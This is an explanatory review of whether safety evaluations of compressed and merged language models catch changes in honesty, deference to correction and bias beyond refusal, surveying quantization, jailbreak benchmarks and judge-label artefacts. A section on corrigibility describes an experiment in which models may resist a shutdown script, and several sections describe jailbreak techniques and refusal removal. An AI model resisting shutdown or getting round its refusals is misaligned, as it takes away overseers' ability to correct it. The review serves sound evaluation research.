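# Do safety tests of compressed and merged language models detect changes beyond refusal?

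## What compression and merging do to a model, and what a disposition is

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. After training, it consists of a fixed set of numbers called weights, about eight billion in a small model and hundreds of billions in a large one. Developers usually run a safety evaluation before they release a model. Many users then run a slightly different version, because they or someone else shrank the model to fit cheaper hardware or blended it with another model. If anyone rechecks the altered model, they mostly count how often it declines harmful requests. It is an empirical question whether that count would also detect a change in something else, such as the model's honesty or its acceptance of correction.

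A *transformation* is any change to a finished model's weights or numerical precision after its main safety evaluation. The *parent* is the original model, and a *build* is a specific file containing a compressed or merged version of the parent.

### Four transformations

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Most developers publish models at 16 bits per weight, which allows tens of thousands of distinct values, while four bits allow only 16. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes one of the simplest 4-bit schemes in llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running models on ordinary computers. The scheme divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores one scale, *s*, for each block. It replaces each weight *w* with *q*, the whole number from −8 to 7 nearest to *w*/*s*. When the model runs, it uses *s* × *q* in place of *w*. With a scale of 0.1, four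 weights from one block change as follows:

| Weight at 16 bits | Weight ÷ scale | Stored 4-bit integer | Weight the model now uses | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| −0.31 | −3.1 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.01 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

No error exceeds half the scale, but the scale depends on the largest weight in the block. If the block also contained a weight of 7.0, the scale would have to rise to 1.0, and these four weights would be reconstructed as 1, 0, 0 and 0. Smaller blocks limit how many weights a large one affects, and llama.cpp's newer "K-quant" schemes give separate scales to small groups inside a larger block of 256. Each additional bit cuts the error variance to about a quarter, under the standard approximation that Kurt uses.

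Download pages often label compressed models GGUF, GPTQ or AWQ. GGUF is a file format that stores the weights and a description of the model in one file, and the weights can have any of many precisions, as Hugging Face's *GGUF* page explains. GPTQ and AWQ are methods for choosing the rounded values, although people often use the names as if they were formats. GPTQ adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to offset the error from those it has. AWQ identifies the weights that most affect the signals passing through the network and reduces their rounding error. Both methods need sample text, and llama.cpp has an option to use it in a comparable way. Whoever compresses the model chooses that text, which influences which weights are treated as important.

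Pruning removes weights instead of rounding them. Pruning the smaller half of the block above would set 0.12 and 0.04 to zero and leave the other two weights unchanged. Coarser methods remove whole parts of the network. The documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool includes a single command that deletes layers 20, 21 and 22 of a model and rounds the rest. Developers often train a pruned model further to recover lost ability, which also changes the remaining weights.

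Distillation produces a new model. A developer collects the outputs of a large teacher and trains a smaller student to reproduce them, and the student's weights need not correspond to the teacher's. The developer's choice of prompts matters a good deal, because the student is not directly trained on behaviour that those prompts never elicit. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by training a small Llama model on text from its own, far larger R1. A model can also undergo more than one transformation, as this one has. *PRISM* (2026), a study of how far models drift under quantization, includes third-party GGUF builds of this student at nominal precisions from eight bits down to two.

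Merging combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically. In the simplest version every weight in the result is the average of the corresponding weights in the originals, so that 0.70 in one model and 0.60 in the other become 0.65. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain why this works only for relatives. The internal units of a network can change places without any effect on its output, so unit 5 in one model may do the job of unit 900 in an unrelated one, and averaging the two yields nonsense. Models that developers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model keep their units in the same places. For such a pair, with weights θ₁ and θ₂, Song and Zheng give a bound:

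loss(average) − mean loss of the two ≤ (L/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here L limits how sharply the loss can curve, and the last term is the squared distance between the models. The bound applies only to the loss, which is an average prediction error, so it doesn't rule out changes in a behaviour that contributes little to that average. Other recipes start from the difference between each fine-tuned model and the common base. Task arithmetic adds these differences up, while TIES and DARE first discard many of the individual parameter differences.

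### The file people run

People quantize models mainly to make them smaller. By the figures in llama.cpp's documentation, the largest Llama 3.1 model shrinks from 1,625 gigabytes to 249 at a common 4-bit setting. Quantizing a model takes little skill. A page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, makes quantized builds for anyone, with no setup. Typically, the developer trains the parent model at 16 bits and evaluates only that version. A volunteer or a company then converts and rounds it, and an application on somebody's laptop downloads the result.

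Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22 percent of recent downloads from Hugging Face, counting image and other models as well as language models. Quantized models rose from 3.8 percent of downloads in 2024 to 12.2 percent in 2025. Merged models accounted for 1.3 percent. Hugging Face has no single official flag for quantized models, so counting them takes some guesswork. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, had to search names and tags for strings such as "gguf" and "4bit".

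Those strings are a poor guide to how the weights were quantized. In *QuantiBias*, a benchmark of stereotyping in quantized models, Ferrara (2026) divided the total size of the stored weights by their number to get the *effective bits per weight*. A build of Qwen3.6-27B labeled 4-bit had 5.235 effective bits per weight. Part of the difference comes from storing scales, since a 16-bit scale shared by 32 weights adds half a bit per weight. Most schemes also keep the more sensitive parts of the network at higher precision. In a "2-bit" build of the same model, Ferrara counted nine different number types, with about 2.1 bits per weight in most of the network, 3.6 in the attention layers and 4.5 in the output layer.

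The margin also varies between models. The recipe that gave 5.235 bits on Qwen gave 4.901 on Google's Gemma-4-31B, and llama.cpp's own table for Llama-3.1-8B lists four builds with a 4 in their names, ranging from 4.46 to 4.89 bits. A safety result for "the 4-bit version" may therefore come from a file that was compressed less than another 4-bit file. Ferrara points out that even identical files can compute at different precision, depending on the software that serves them. A tester who wants a result to apply to other copies of the model has to record the exact file, its measured bits and the program that ran it.

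### Ability, refusal and disposition

An *ability* is something a model can do, such as solving a school arithmetic problem. Tests of ability have right answers, and makers of compressed models run them routinely because customers notice lost ability first.

*Refusal* means declining a request, such as one for instructions to build a bomb. Testers measure it as the share of harmful requests that the model declines.

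A *disposition* is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that illustrates the idea. A model works through a list of mathematics problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it learns that the next use of the command will trigger a script that shuts it down. The experimenters then watch whether the model finds a way to keep answering. The mathematics problems measure ability, and there is no harmful request to refuse. The model could either accept the shutdown or try to keep answering, and its *propensity* to keep answering is how often it chooses to do so.

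A single run of such a test reveals little about a disposition. Thorstad objects that the models in the experiment were told to finish a task and had no reason to treat the shutdown as more than an interruption, so carrying on might show diligence more than resistance. Repeating the test while varying the wording, the stakes and the clarity of the instruction would show whether the tendency persists, but this takes longer than counting refusals.

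A readiness to refuse harmful requests is also a disposition, but developers train it directly and test it heavily, and there is a theoretical reason to think this makes it a bad proxy for other dispositions. Ferrara's argument starts from how a model chooses each word, by comparing scores for the candidates. Let *m* be the margin by which the model's current choice beats the alternative, and suppose rounding adds a random error of typical size σ to that margin. The choice then flips with probability Φ(−*m*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of a flip is 16 percent when the margin is one σ and about 3 in 100,000 when it is four σ. The same rounding error can therefore overturn a habit that no one trained on purpose, if its margin is small, and leave a heavily trained refusal with a large margin intact.

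Ferrara presents this as a plausible mechanism, not a proof. It also depends on the assumption that rounding error behaves like noise with no preferred direction. That is reasonable for quantization but much less so for distillation or merging, which move the weights towards a particular target.

### Deference to correction

One disposition has a special claim on anyone who expects to repair a model later. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they set four minimum conditions:

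1. The agent puts up with its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off, and preferably helps.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' power to correct it, including in any new agents that it builds.

Soares and colleagues wanted a system that not only behaved well but also had no incentive to resist correction, and no test of outputs can establish that lack of incentive. A tester can observe *deference to correction*, which is whether the model accepts being corrected, modified or shut down when the occasion arises. Deference doesn't always accompany other virtues. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent separate objectives for deference, truthfulness and ordinary usefulness. It proves that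 an agent can meet the core conditions for corrigibility and still do net harm, or do net good while violating them, so a high helpfulness score is not evidence of deference.

The case for caring about small changes in this disposition rests largely on an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In an essay also titled *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) reasoned that an agent that only roughly understands what its overseers want will still know that they would like its understanding to improve. If it is corrigible enough, it will help them find and fix its remaining faults, and it will build successors that are more corrigible than itself. Developers then don't have to hit an exact target, as long as they start somewhere in a broad "basin of attraction" from which continued correction leads the rest of the way. On this view, a slightly flawed model is safe because it keeps being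 corrected, but rounding or merging done after the last correction falls outside that process. It may shift the build's deference when the developer is no longer looking, so the build may be outside the basin even if its parent was inside. The person who made the build may have neither the means nor the intention to train it further.

Christiano gave two caveats that apply to compression. Some changes that look small could still push an agent out of the basin, and corrigibility learned from data does not protect against failures of robustness, in which a model breaks down under conditions unlike those of its training. Thorstad doubts that existing arguments show that shutting down a dangerous agent would be difficult. Developers today can also retrain or delete a model whether or not it would cooperate, so a loss of deference in a chatbot on a laptop does little harm. The loss matters more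 as compressed or merged models run as agents with access to the systems that monitor them, or help to test and train other models.

### Coverage and resolution

A test can miss a change in disposition through a failure of *coverage*, meaning that none of its prompts give the model an occasion to show the behaviour. For example, a set of 500 harmful requests gives a model no occasion to resist shutdown or flatter a user. Running the set at greater length or with a better judge (a language model that labels the answers) will not fix this, so a different test is needed. Ferrara criticises standard safety checks for this kind of failure, because they do not sample the stereotypes that a model produces unprompted in open-ended answers.

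A failure of *resolution* occurs when a test covers the behavior that changed but the average score hides the change. Suppose that a parent answers 160 of 200 honesty questions truthfully. Its build gives false answers to 20 questions that the parent got right, and true answers to 20 that the parent got wrong. Both score 80 percent. Yet the build has *flipped* on 40 questions, meaning that its answer falls in a different category from the parent's, and it is worse for a user who depends on the 20 it now gets wrong. Comparing the two sets of answers item by item would reveal this without further testing. Sampling error is harder to fix. With 200 questions, a score near 80 percent has a standard error of almost three points, so a real decline of that size could easily be mistaken for chance.

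Both failures occur in a broad safety suite that reports a single number. If 20 of its 1,000 items concern shutdown and a build reverses its answer on all of them, the overall score falls by two points. Reporting those items separately would reveal the reversal, although 20 items are too few to measure smaller changes.

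## Refusal and jailbreak tests before and after compression

Refusal tests do not measure honesty or deference to correction, so they can reveal a change in either only if refusal tends to change with it. Their usefulness as a proxy also depends on how well they measure refusal, and published comparisons of original and compressed models disagree on how compression affects it. Some report that 4-bit models lose most of their refusals, others that quantization makes little difference, and a few that it makes models refuse more.

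### The test, step by step

The tester first chooses the prompts, and most of the studies in this section use AdvBench, a set of 520 short, direct harmful instructions. A jailbreak test disguises such requests as fiction or role play, appends text that has previously bypassed refusal, or forces the model to begin its reply with a few compliant words. Careful testers also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

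Decoding settings determine how the model picks each word. Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring candidate, while sampling draws one at random. A higher *temperature* makes sampling pick unlikely candidates more often. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a refusal benchmark, reports that average rates varied little across three sampled runs of 26 open-weight models. Individual answers are less stable. In Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B changed its decision rose from 5.1 percent at temperature 0 to 23.6 percent at temperature 1. *Q-resafe* (2025), a study of safety repair for quantized models, shows a Llama-2 model that stopped refusing when the temperature dropped from 0.9 to 0.7. One of its tests therefore generates 49 replies to each request under different settings.

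Each reply then needs a label. The simplest method searches for stock phrases such as "I cannot". Other methods use a judge model or a classifier trained for the purpose, such as Llama Guard or WildGuard. Human labels are the usual standard for checking these methods, but few studies collect many of them.

The tester uses the labels to calculate a refusal rate or an attack success rate, then compares that rate between parent and build on the same prompts. The two rates don't have to add up to 100 percent, because a garbled or evasive reply is neither a refusal nor a successful attack.

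### How the label changes the result

A language model stores intermediate results for earlier text in a key-value (KV) cache, which many servers compress to save memory. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B 200 harmful prompts, each after a long neutral text, once with the full cache and once with 30 percent of it. The refusal rate measured by keywords fell from 98.0 to 80.5 percent, while the rate measured by a classifier went from 99.0 to 99.5 percent. A human annotator reviewed the 56 replies on which the two methods disagreed and agreed with the classifier on 53, which indicates that the model was still refusing, but less often in the usual phrases. For Llama-3.2-3B, the keyword rate fell from 96 to 39 percent while the classifier rate stayed at 100 percent.

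Keyword counts do not always give a false alarm. On a different set of 200 prompts, the keyword and classifier counts both fell by 4.5 points, but only the classifier's decline was statistically significant.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, set out when such errors matter. Let π be the true refusal rate, *s* the share of real refusals that a detector catches, and *c* the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. The measured rate is

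*m* = *s*π + (1 − *c*)(1 − π)

If the detector's sensitivity *s* and specificity *c* are the same for parent and build, the measured change in refusal rate is (*s* + *c* − 1) times the true one. A detector that beats chance can then understate a change, but it cannot create a false one or reverse a real one. This may no longer hold if compression alters how the model phrases its refusals. Suppose parent and build both refuse 60 percent of requests and the detector never mistakes another reply for a refusal. If it catches 90 percent of the parent's refusals but only 75 percent of the build's, the measured rate drops from 54 to 45 percent although the true rate is unchanged.

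In eight models with fewer than two billion parameters, the initial keyword detector found only a third of the refusals in a sample that two people had labelled. The sample deliberately included known failures. The detector missed some refusals because its phrase list did not match the typographic apostrophes in one model family's output, and others because it checked only the first 200 characters. A corrected detector measured a 4.7-point fall in refusal at 4 bits. After calibration against the human labels, the fall was 3.6 points, and harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points. The calibration assumes that human and automatic labels relate in the same way at both precisions, and the sample was too small to test this well.

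A judge model can also err in the opposite direction, by undercounting harmful replies. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, forced the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and counted how often the model continued to comply. For 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, the judge's labels showed a rise of 6.2 points in harmful output, while Kaya's own labels showed a rise of 19.4, with a wide interval of 6.0 to 33.4. Many replies reached the 128-token limit just as they began to comply, and Kaya counted these as harmful while the judge tended not to.

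Some suites avoid labelling by asking multiple-choice questions about safety. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tried one on Llama-3.1-8B and on an "abliterated" copy, whose ability to refuse had been deliberately removed. Both scored 73.9 percent, because the copy could still recognise which answers were safe. On 1,067 open-ended questions, however, a judge model rated 93 percent of the original's answers safe and 63 percent of the copy's.

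Kharinaev and colleagues also had five linguists rate over 4,000 answers, and the judge's ratings matched theirs 92 percent of the time. The linguists counted unsafe answers separately from gibberish or repetition. Under a 2-bit method called QUIP#, the share of safe answers fell from 90.6 to 78.8 percent, while unsafe answers rose by about six points and gibberish or repetition by nearly as much. Reporting only the fall in safe answers would therefore have made the rise in unsafe answers look about twice as large as it was.

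### Where quality held and refusal fell

Makers of compressed models often check that a build still writes well and take this as evidence that it is still safe. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this inference on six models from four families, the largest with about seven billion parameters. The data have 51 rows, each pairing one model with one format. They include GGUF builds at several precisions, five AWQ builds and six GPTQ builds. Six rows are baselines, at 16 bits where possible and otherwise at the highest precision available.

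For each row Kadadekar measured writing quality, partly with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an output with that of a reference text. The safety tests used 468 prompts per row on refusal, jailbreaks, truthfulness and bias. A row counts as *hidden-danger* if quality stays within two points of the baseline, or improves, while refusal falls by at least ten. Nine rows met this rule, and a tenth came close:

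| Model | Build | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
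| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B (near-hidden) | GGUF Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds are hidden-danger rows, against two of the 34 compressed GGUF builds. None of the 22 GGUF builds at Q4_K_M or above is a hidden-danger row, and refusal changed by no more than 2.73 points in any of them, according to the judge model's scores. The gap is surprising because AWQ, GPTQ and Q4_K_M are all nominally 4-bit formats. However, Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in different software from the others, so the rounding method may not account for all of it.

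The quality gains in the two Llama-3.2-1B builds, the most dramatic rows, do not reflect better writing. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3*, which reports the same scores, attributes the gains to degenerate, repetitive output that the quality metrics rewarded. A check for repetition might have flagged both builds.

The judge model also recorded smaller refusal losses than those in the table, at most 56.82 points for AWQ and 51.36 for GPTQ. Its largest change among the Q3_K_S builds was 8.18 points, so the Llama-3.2-1B row would miss the ten-point threshold if refusals were measured by the judge. On one Mistral build, the keyword and judge measures of refusal differed by 65 points. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9 percent, and Kadadekar reports that none of the ten classifications changed. The refusal losses in the small Llama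 builds are too large for the choice of judge to explain, but the results for rows near the threshold are less certain.

Quality could not have predicted the losses. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and every pair correlated positively in some models and negatively in others.

### A screen based on how refusals begin

Builds that lost refusals also worded the remaining ones differently. Their openings became more varied and the refusals longer. Kadadekar turned this into a screen called the Refusal Template Stability Index, which combines four changes from the baseline:

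- the share of refusals with the most common opening
- the proportion of distinct openings
- the entropy of the openings, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its refusals across them
- the average length of a refusal

The index scales each change to a value between 0 and 1, then adds the values, weighting each by how strongly that change correlates with lost refusals. With a cutoff of 0.10, the screen flagged all ten rows in the table for full safety testing and left 23 of the 45 non-baseline rows in a low-risk group.

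Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cutoffs on the same 45 rows that the screen sorted. Refitting the weights with one row left out at a time gave the same result, but the features and cutoffs stayed fixed. Even without this problem, detecting ten cases out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate of 72 percent. The proportion of distinct openings caught nine of the ten by itself. Kadadekar therefore says anyone using the screen elsewhere should recalibrate it. The screen also saves little work, since the tester must run harmful prompts and collect refusals before computing it.

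### Refusal inside the network

If refusal has an identifiable internal mechanism, testers might inspect it instead of reading replies. Researchers subtract a model's average internal activations on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones to get the *refusal direction*. Removing this direction from the activations largely stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. To compare a build with its parent, testers compute the cosine similarity of their refusal directions, which is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

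Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B before and after compression. Its similarity to the original was at least 0.99 in quantized models, but ranged from 0.34 to 0.90 in models with half their weights pruned. They concluded that quantization is safer than pruning because it preserves the direction. They also reduced the success of most attacks on pruned models by strengthening the original direction in one layer.

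Their evidence for the link is weaker than the conclusion suggests. They ran attacks only on models whose direction had moved, so they report no attack success rates for the quantized builds. Two of the pruned Llama-2 builds had almost the same similarity (0.34 and 0.35), but the first answered 60 percent of plain harmful requests and the second answered 17 percent, compared with 16 percent for the parent. The scores also rely on matching stock phrases.

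In Kadadekar's results, by contrast, similarity stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ build examined, including those that had lost more than half of their refusals. Three other probes were no better at identifying these builds. Neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the rest, but this was true in harmless and dangerous builds alike. Activations can also shift along a direction even when the direction itself is preserved. Kaya measured such shifts in builds of Qwen2.5-3B. One build complied more often, but several others moved nearly as far away from refusal without complying more. On present evidence, these measurements cannot replace testing a build with prompts.

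### Settings on the server

A host can weaken a model's refusals without changing its weights. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, rounded the KV cache of eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They mainly measured the share of the parent's refusals that turned into compliance. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals, while its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3 percent.

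No bit width was safe for every model. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at 6 bits, but its perplexity also grew 1,803-fold, so an ordinary perplexity check would have caught the failure. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8 percent of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8 percent at 2 bits. Settings used in production also reduced refusals. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, one 8-bit floating-point cache format made Qwen comply with 30.3 percent of the requests it had refused at full precision, and a more precise 8-bit format made it comply with 7.1 percent.

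This measure counts changes in only one direction, so random instability can raise it but never lower it. Instability cannot explain the vLLM figures, since evenly spaced 8-bit rounding changed only 0.2 percent of Qwen's refusals. However, the measure does not show when a model has lost the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, as Yi-1.5-9B did at 2 bits. It complied with more than half of the unsafe requests that it had previously refused, and its refusals of safe requests rose from 2.0 to 85.2 percent.

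Sampling temperature is another server setting. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models at every combination of three precisions and six temperatures, and used six judge models to label about 322,000 replies. Attack success stayed level or fell in seven of the nine models when they went from 16 bits to 4-bit AWQ. It rose clearly only in SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model before quantization, from 18.5 to 36.0 percent. Higher temperatures made vulnerable models' decisions much less stable, even where the average attack success rate barely changed. Quantization and temperature together generally did no more damage than the sum of their separate effects. This is reassuring for strongly aligned models, but models still need to be tested at the temperature users will get.

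### Why the findings conflict

The judge, the bit width and the model size each explain part of the disagreement. Kadadekar's largest losses occur in models of one to three billion parameters, and 2-bit builds generally do worse than 4-bit ones. But at the same nominal precision, Prasad and Pal found AWQ mostly harmless and Kadadekar found it mostly harmful. The ranking of methods also changes from one model to the next. In the open-ended test by Kharinaev and colleagues, a 4-bit method called QUIK left Llama's safety score unchanged, while AWQ lowered it by 3.6 points. On Mistral, QUIK lowered the score by 8.4 points and AWQ by only 1.7.

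A compressed build's weights are its parent's weights plus a rounding error. If any disturbance of that size pushed a given model towards compliance, random errors of the same size should do so too. Kaya tested this on two models whose 4-bit builds had shifted in opposite directions. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued more harmful replies after a forced start than its parent did. The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 percent of jailbreak prompts, against 45.0 percent for its parent.

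Shuffled and Gaussian errors shifted the models in both directions, and the average shift was close to zero. Subtracting the real error instead of adding it (*W* − *E*) reversed the estimated shift in both models, though neither reversal was significant by itself. Halving or doubling the error changed the shift roughly in proportion. AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's, and Q4_K_M shifted neither model.

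The direction of the change therefore depends on the particular build. Ferrara's assumption that rounding acts like noise with no preferred direction holds reasonably well across many possible errors, but a published file contains only one of those errors, so everyone who downloads it gets the same bias. Two audits of "4-bit Llama" can disagree and both be correct if they test different builds. Kaya's controls cover only two small models, so the explanation may not extend to large ones.

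### Refusal as an early warning

If someone has checked the refusal labels, a change in the refusal rate shows that the build treats those prompts differently, but not that it is more or less safe overall. Kaya's Llama build resisted more jailbreaks, but its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the same style also rose by 5.7 points. Among the eight small models that Abbas and colleagues tested, refusal of safe prompts at 4 bits rose by 22.4 points in one Qwen model and fell by 15.2 points in another.

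An unchanged rate is weaker evidence than a changed one. Individual responses may have changed in ways that cancel out. In Kaya's 8-bit builds, the judged label changed on 3 to 10 percent of forced-start prompts, with no significant change in the rate. The test may also be too easy. One parent model in the study by Abbas and colleagues refused 99.8 percent of AdvBench, so its refusal rate could hardly rise, and a moderate weakening might not have shown up on such openly harmful requests.

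Refusal could still plausibly serve as an early warning of other changes. Xu and colleagues argue that refusal depends on a few internal dimensions that carry little of the network's total signal. If those dimensions have a fraction α of the average energy, their signal-to-noise ratio is also α times the average. They suggest an α between 0.001 and 0.01, which would make refusal 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding than the representation as a whole. If this is right, refusal should fail before most other behaviour shows damage.

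Kaya's half-strength error is consistent with this. It barely changed how well Llama predicted text, but it lowered compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 points. Damaging refusal can also make a model worse in other ways. The abliterated Llama in the study by Kharinaev and colleagues gave fewer correct answers to factual questions, 58.7 percent compared with 68.4 percent.

A tester could get an earlier warning by choosing borderline prompts. Ferrara's argument about margins implies that compression should change the results for jailbreaks the parent model only just resists before it changes the results for plain requests. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) also applies this argument to quantized agents.

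The same argument also supports the case against, since a disposition that no one trained on purpose may give way before refusal does. Xu and colleagues chose a range for α that would explain the gap between perplexity and refusal, rather than measuring α directly across models. They also studied rounding of the cache, not of the weights. Their argument compares refusal with the representation as a whole, but honesty or deference to correction might depend on equally few and faint dimensions. In that case, the argument would give no reason to expect refusal to fail first.

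In Kaya's tests, Qwen's build shifted when the tester forced the start of a reply but not on ordinary jailbreak prompts, and Llama's did the reverse. If one refusal test can miss a change that shows up on another in the same file, there is little reason to expect either to reliably signal a change in honesty. In a small example from Kharinaev and colleagues, a 4-bit QUIK build of Llama matched its parent on open-ended safety, but its factual consistency score fell from 0.588 to 0.550. On Ferrara's stereotyping benchmark, the refusal rate likewise stayed flat in models whose other behaviour had changed. Merging and distillation give even less reason to rely on refusal tests, because they can push a model towards new behaviour without changing its refusals.

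A sudden change in refusal rate is still a good reason to test a build more widely, but a steady rate doesn't justify skipping those tests. Researchers have to measure refusal and other dispositions on the same builds to learn how often the others change while refusal stays steady.

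## Studies that measure refusal and other behaviour on the same models

Broad tests of compressed models began to appear in 2024. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) tested three models under five compression methods on eight dimensions of trustworthiness. The 4-bit versions scored close to the original models, while 3-bit versions and models with half their weights pruned scored much worse. Moderate quantization improved some scores, including those for ethics and fairness.

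In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) measured toxicity and bias separately. They compressed four models from the Llama-2 and Tülu-2 families in 35 ways each. Some tests measured toxicity in the models' writing, and in others the models had to choose between social groups in ambiguous questions. As pruning got heavier, toxicity fell while biased choices held steady or increased. Part of the fall in toxicity was spurious because the classifiers rated broken English as harmless. Models pruned with the crudest method scored close to zero on toxicity because their output was no longer language.

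One experiment by Xu, Gupta and colleagues comes closer to measuring honesty. They pruned half of the weights of Tülu-2-7B's base model, then gave it the same instruction training as the uncompressed Tülu-2-7B. The uncompressed model scored 57.7 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and gave toxic replies to 0.10 percent of prompts in another test. Across four pruning methods and two patterns of pruning, the pruned models were no more toxic, but they scored between 35.5 and 42.0 on TruthfulQA.

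The order of pruning and instruction training also mattered. With the pruning method SparseGPT, pruning after instruction training kept truthfulness at 57.5 but gave a conversation score of 4.12 out of 10. Pruning before training raised the conversation score to 5.18 but lowered truthfulness to 36.5. A developer who chose between the two models by toxicity and conversation quality would have picked the less truthful one. But toxicity is not a measure of refusal, and neither 2024 study settles whether refusal can stay the same while another behaviour changes.

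### Stereotypes under steady refusal

Ferrara's QuantiBias measures whether models endorse stereotypes, a propensity that refusal tests do not sample. Its main probe consists of 320 open-ended requests in eight languages that leave room for the model to volunteer a stereotype. A judge model decides whether the answer endorses it. QuantiBias also tests the same builds on harmful requests, safe requests that sound alarming, and BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. In the ambiguous BBQ questions, the text gives too little information to single anyone out, and the correct answer is that the information is insufficient.

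The results for Qwen3.6-27B, in percent, are as follows:

| Test | 16 bits | 5.24 bits | 2.79 bits | 1.13 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| Safe requests refused | 33.2 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 34.0 |
| Ambiguous BBQ questions correct | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| Knowledge questions correct (MMLU-Redux) | 94.7 | 95.2 | 93.4 | 87.7 |
| Stereotype in open-ended answer, Claude Sonnet 5 as judge | not run | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
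| Stereotype in open-ended answer, Qwen3-8B as judge | not run | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

These figures strongly support the claim that a model can pass the short checks and still produce stereotypes in about a quarter of its open-ended answers. On Gemma-4-31B, refusal stayed near 96 percent and BBQ accuracy near 99 percent, while Claude found stereotypes in 27.6 percent of answers at 4.9 bits and 31.7 percent at 2.2 bits. The rate was between 20 and 30 percent for five smaller model families, though Claude judged only 60 answers per build. A second outside judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with Claude on 85 percent of 160 answers.

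However, a gap present at every precision is not evidence of change. Ferrara did not run the open-ended probe on the 16-bit model, so there is no figure for the parent. If the parent also produces unprompted stereotypes in 24 percent of its answers, the 4-bit build is no more biased than the model its developer evaluated. The problem would then be that the original evaluation also missed this bias. Ferrara describes the quantized model as reaching users "measurably more biased", but these data cannot show that.

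The 8-bit builds of the five smaller families are the nearest substitute for a parent, since 8-bit rounding usually changes little. Between 8 and 2 bits, no family's stereotype rate changed by more than its margin of error under either judge. Ferrara estimates that detecting an effect of the expected size would take several hundred to over a thousand paired prompts per build.

### The dispute between the judges

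The other claim is that stereotyping rises with compression. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the rate nearly doubles between the 4-bit and 1-bit models and rises in all eight languages. With Claude judging the same answers, the rate is much higher and roughly flat. Under Ferrara's rule, a build fails the benchmark if open-ended bias rises as precision falls while the other tests stay flat. Qwen3.6-27B therefore clearly fails when Qwen3-8B is the judge and arguably passes when Claude is.

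The Qwen judge deserves less trust because it belongs to the same family as the model under test, and its ratings in the 160-answer comparison did not correlate with those of either outside judge. An outside judge also regraded the 48 endorsements that the Qwen judge had found at one bit. It found no biased content in 10 of them and a generalisation about a group in another 33, and it rated none at the top of the severity scale. Ferrara therefore calls the rise provisional.

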